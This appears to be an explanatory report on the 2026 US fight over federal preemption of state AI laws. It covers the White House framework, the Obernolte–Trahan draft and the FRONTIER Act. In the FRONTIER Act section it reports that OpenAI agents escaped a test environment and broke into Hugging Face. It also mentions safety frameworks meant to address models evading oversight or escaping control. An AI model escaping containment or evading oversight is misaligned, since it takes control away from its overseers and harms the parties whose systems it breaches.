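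Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked what a "truthful output" was and how the administration would determine the truth. Kratsios referred her to a White House budget office memo, which he described as guidance on what agencies buy. That left open how Commerce would judge a state law.

Kratsios was clearer about catastrophic risk when George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked how policymakers should plan for AI that improves itself and might become superintelligent. He wanted federal money for research on the problem, but thought that regulating "hypothetical harms" not yet demonstrated could do more harm than good. That is an objection to the purpose of laws like SB 53, whether they are state or federal.

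The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California, called the order unconstitutional. She objected that Washington would block the states "while here in Congress, we do nothing," though she did not defend every state law. Luz Rivas, another California Democrat, called the order a new version of the moratorium.

### The March framework

On March 20 the administration published the recommendations that Trump had asked Kratsios and Sacks to prepare. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is four pages long and is not a draft bill. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws "that impose undue burdens" and sets three specific limits on the states:

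- They could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate and tied to foreign policy and national security.
- They could not "unduly burden" people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.
- They could not penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centers and their rules for government use of AI.

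In return, Congress would pass some federal rules. Most of the new duties for AI companies concern children. Services that minors are likely to use would need features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. They would also need age checks, though a parent's attestation could be enough. Parents would get controls over privacy and screen time. Congress would also keep data centers from raising household electricity bills and consider protecting people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness. The courts would still decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted work.

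The framework offers much less on the most advanced models. National security agencies would need the technical capacity to understand what these models can do and would plan for the dangers, partly by consulting the developers. Developers would not have to test their models, publish safety plans or report incidents, and Congress would not create a new AI regulator. The framework would almost certainly preempt SB 53 because that law regulates AI development.

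The framework is less clear about state laws protecting children. The December order had told Kratsios and Sacks not to propose preempting lawful state AI laws on child safety. The framework says Congress should not stop states from enforcing "their own generally applicable laws protecting children," and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as an example. A state law written only for chatbots that talk to teenagers is about child safety but may not be generally applicable, so the wording doesn't guarantee that states could enforce it. Hawley was nonetheless confident that the framework saved children's safety laws, according to Nextgov.

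Kratsios promoted the framework at an Axios conference on March 25. GovCIO's *White House Sets Sights on National AI Legislation by 2027* reported that he called it a "North Star" for Congress and said the work was in "the early innings," and that the White House wanted a law by the end of the year. He also described the bargain more openly than before, saying, "We believe that we can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it ..."

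The proposal is a change from 2025, when Kratsios asked for uniform rules but would not commit to any of the national requirements John Hickenlooper suggested. Two defeats in Congress had shown that preemption alone could not pass, and the proposal's additions respond to demands that Marsha Blackburn and others had made when the moratorium failed. Kratsios's position on AI regulation in general hardly changed.

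### What counts as an undue burden

The strength of the preemption would depend heavily on the word "undue." Six days after the framework came out, the law professor David Rubenstein argued in Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* that "undue burden" has no established meaning in federal preemption law. The phrase comes from court cases on state laws that burden interstate trade, in which a judge weighs that burden against the law's local benefits.

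Rubenstein saw two problems with applying the phrase to AI. The old test concerns burdens on commerce between states, while the framework concerns burdens on developing and using AI. A law could leave interstate trade alone and still slow the adoption of AI. The framework also doesn't mention weighing the state's reasons. Suppose a bias audit costs an employer $20,000 a year and prevents a good deal of unlawful discrimination. A court applying the old test would consider both the cost and the benefit, but under the framework's wording it might consider only the cost.

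The phrase "generally applicable" raises a similar difficulty. Discrimination law applies to all employers, but a requirement to audit hiring software applies only to those using the software. Rubenstein thought companies would argue that the audit requirement is AI-specific and therefore preempted. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* found very little agreement among experts about what the phrase means in AI preemption proposals.

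Rubenstein also doubted that general laws would fill the gap. In lawsuits over suicides and violence, AI companies have argued that chatbots are services and so fall outside product liability law. They have also argued that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to chatbots for therapy. If courts agree, the laws that the framework preserves would do little in those cases, and states would have trouble writing better ones.

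The administration does not appear to have answered the point about "undue burden" directly. The closest thing to a reply came the day before Rubenstein's article, when Kratsios called the framework "a tailored approach" that "allows states to take action" and gave state procurement as his example. That example shows that some state laws would survive, but not whether a law on hiring or chatbots would. A better defense is that the framework only makes recommendations, so Congress could define an undue burden in the statute. Rubenstein accepted that nothing prevents Congress from adopting the test.

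Supporters were less troubled by the wording. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the free-market think tank R Street praised the passage on undue burdens as "clear instructions" to Congress. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, called the framework a "good-faith first attempt."

Members of Congress had already begun writing their own bills. House Democrats introduced one in March to protect state AI laws from federal preemption, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii filed a companion bill in the Senate. Blackburn published a draft that closely followed the White House's framework but let states give minors more protection than the draft's federal rules did.

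## Congress, the states and safety groups, April to December 2026

While Congress considered the White House's request to block state AI laws, states kept writing them, but with a narrower scope. Governors had vetoed or derailed broader bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems. The Associated Press reported on June 14 that legislators were returning with bills on particular problems, such as chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI, and the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe. Colorado had begun to retreat from its own broad act in August 2025, when it postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, to give legislators time to revise it.

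### State laws on catastrophic risk

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of December 2025 resembles California's SB 53. It requires developers of the largest models to have protocols for preventing disasters such as a biological weapons attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack. The two laws differ in details such as the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and generally 15 days in California.

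Kratsios complains about a patchwork of differences like this one, but this one would burden a developer little, because reporting every incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. A better objection is that New York would then in effect set the deadline for the whole country.

Illinois legislators went further with a bill that would make developers hire an independent auditor to check whether they were following their own safety policies. It passed almost unanimously and was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision in mid-June. Such an audit can catch a company that breaks its policies, but not one whose policies are too weak. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, was not worried about Trump's order and told the AP that Illinois is "pretty independent."

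The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026). EPIC is right about the president, but an agency can preempt state laws if Congress has authorized it to, and Congress can preempt them itself by passing a new statute.

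### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had questioned Kratsios in January, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a proposal for such a statute, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them. The sponsors released the 269-page text as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill.

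The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people and businesses use or deploy AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, the blocked laws would include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, which covers watermarking of AI-generated content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but Roll Call found that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

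In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework would cover the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the response to safety incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also require outside audits and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal*. States would lose the right to write these rules, but their attorneys general could still enforce them.

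Another law firm thought many companies were overestimating the draft's practical importance. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the frontier requirements would not apply to most businesses, which only use AI models.

The House draft's duties for developers brought it much closer to a real federal standard than anything Kratsios had proposed. The White House's March framework contained no such duties, and the administration still preferred voluntary measures. Days before the draft came out, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of putting strict requirements on companies.

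Laws on development would not always be easy to tell from laws on use. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from a center-right think tank, says the draft largely preserves state authority over deployment but asks where development ends and deployment begins. A state might require companion chatbots to respond safely when a user talks about suicide. A company could comply by adding a filter to the finished product, which looks like deployment, or by retraining the model, which looks like development. If only retraining worked well, the company could fairly argue that the state was regulating development.

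### Objections to the draft

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, called preemption a "generational mistake." He said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling and stop state lawmakers from dealing with new harms. His group had already started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

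The description is accurate for frontier safety, because Illinois could not demand stronger audits than the federal ones until the three years were up. It is less accurate for harms from how businesses use AI, because the draft left those to the states. Opponents told Roll Call, however, that the preemption would reach further in practice than the sponsors intended.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, was open to a bargain in principle. He liked that the draft addressed catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify blocking state safeguards. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said. He added that states had already done far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection. That comparison is a little unfair, since the draft would have left most such state laws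 in place.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, defended it in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. She argued that 50 different state laws would make it harder to compete with China "while doing little to improve consumer protections." She also said that the draft let states and parents go on protecting children, and that its three-year limit would keep Congress engaged as the technology changed.

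But opposition to the draft was broad. A House Democratic commission on AI said it fell short, and the AP described "withering criticism from key Democrats and Republicans." The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

### The White House's offer

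Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating a different deal in the Senate. On June 10, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the administration would support three online safety measures if Congress blocked state AI laws for three years. The measures were the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect minors from certain harms; the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness; and federal age verification. Marsha Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

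The offer met much of the demand for child safety laws that had led Blackburn to abandon the 2025 moratorium. It also fit the "give and take" Kratsios had described in March.

But the proposed protections dealt with different problems from many of the state laws they would replace. The Kids Online Safety Act would not make a developer check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the package blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act and contained only these three measures, no developer would have to make that check for three years. The package would then fail Steinhauser's test on catastrophic risk, even if it did a lot for children. Free speech groups also opposed it.

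### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, the six sponsors of the June draft introduced a smaller bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. The new bill leaves out the draft's material on the workforce and other subjects and greatly expands the part on frontier models.

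That month, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the incident seems to have entered the debate at once. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Houchin said, without naming a company, that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week," and argued that such incidents should not be kept private.

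The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) then sets duties by size:

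- **Every frontier developer**, meaning one that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, would publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. The report would include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments.
- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly independent audit.
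- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face assessments by verification organizations that the Commerce Department licenses.

The spending test would cover some companies that the June draft did not. A laboratory that earned $100 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be far below the draft's $500 million revenue threshold but would count as large under the FRONTIER Act.

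The assessments would also go beyond the Illinois audit, because the verification organization would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, not only whether the company follows its own plan. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. The bill sets no fixed limit on the risk, so a model that promised enormous medical benefits could pass with a higher chance of disaster than a less useful one. People could reasonably disagree about who should decide whether the benefits justify the risk.

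The bill's strongest power would let the secretary of commerce order a company to suspend or restrict work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also stop other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model for the same reason by any other means.

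In January, Kratsios objected to regulating "hypothetical harms," which is hard to reconcile with a law that lets the government halt a model before it has hurt anyone.

### Which state laws the FRONTIER Act would block

The FRONTIER Act would block fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but its section on state law has no end date. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits of that work, and reporting safety incidents to governments. It exempts general laws that do not target AI developers, rules on the use of AI, laws protecting minors, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The two texts would probably affect the main kinds of state law as follows.

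| State law | June draft (three years) | FRONTIER Act (no end date) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Blocked | Mostly blocked |
| California's training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Blocked | Probably kept |
| California's watermarking rules (part of SB 942) | Blocked | Probably kept |
| Chatbot rules that protect minors | Kept if they regulate use | Kept |
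| Rules for employers that use hiring software | Kept | Kept |

The wording could lead to lawsuits because "new" could mean obligations that go beyond federal law, or only those that states create after the bill passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. The sponsors say they want a uniform national standard, so they probably mean the first. On a plain reading, a state could still pass a law making developers pay for a catastrophe their model caused, because such a law is not about disclosure, audits or reporting. Developers would surely argue that it conflicted with the federal system.

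The bill also leaves a gap below the computing threshold. Its federal duties apply only to developers that have trained a model above the threshold, but its ban on state rules covers developers of any AI model. A company that trains a specialized biology model with a tenth of the threshold amount would owe no federal report on whether the model could help make a weapon, and a state could not require one. For such a company, the bill would work like the moratorium. The Commerce Department could not close the gap by lowering the threshold, because the bill allows the department only to raise it.

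Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor of the bill, said it covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and spares startups "unnecessary federal red tape." The bill's duties do apply only to those companies, but this narrow scope weakens Kratsios's argument that preemption helps startups. The state laws the FRONTIER Act would replace apply mostly to big developers, and a startup selling hiring software would still face different rules in different states. The better argument for the bill is that catastrophic risk crosses state lines and the federal government has more of the expertise needed to judge it.

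Trahan described the bill as a single standard for the largest developers to build on. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it "not perfect" and only a first step, but said Congress needed something that could pass.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to its energy and science committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. The Center Square, in an undated report written after the March framework, found that no federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so if the FRONTIER Act does not become law by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

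### The midterms

Democrats won a congressional majority in November and will take control in January. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, quickly called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). It also hoped for more attention to consumer protection.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want "heavy-handed" rules, but notes that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He sees this as an opportunity for a modest law that addresses the main concerns.

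Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to pass a strict federal standard. The same is true of the bill that House Democrats introduced in March to protect state AI laws, but its supporters don't need it to pass, because state laws stay in force when Congress does nothing. The White House does need a new statute to get what Kratsios has asked for, and from January it will need more Democratic help to pass one.
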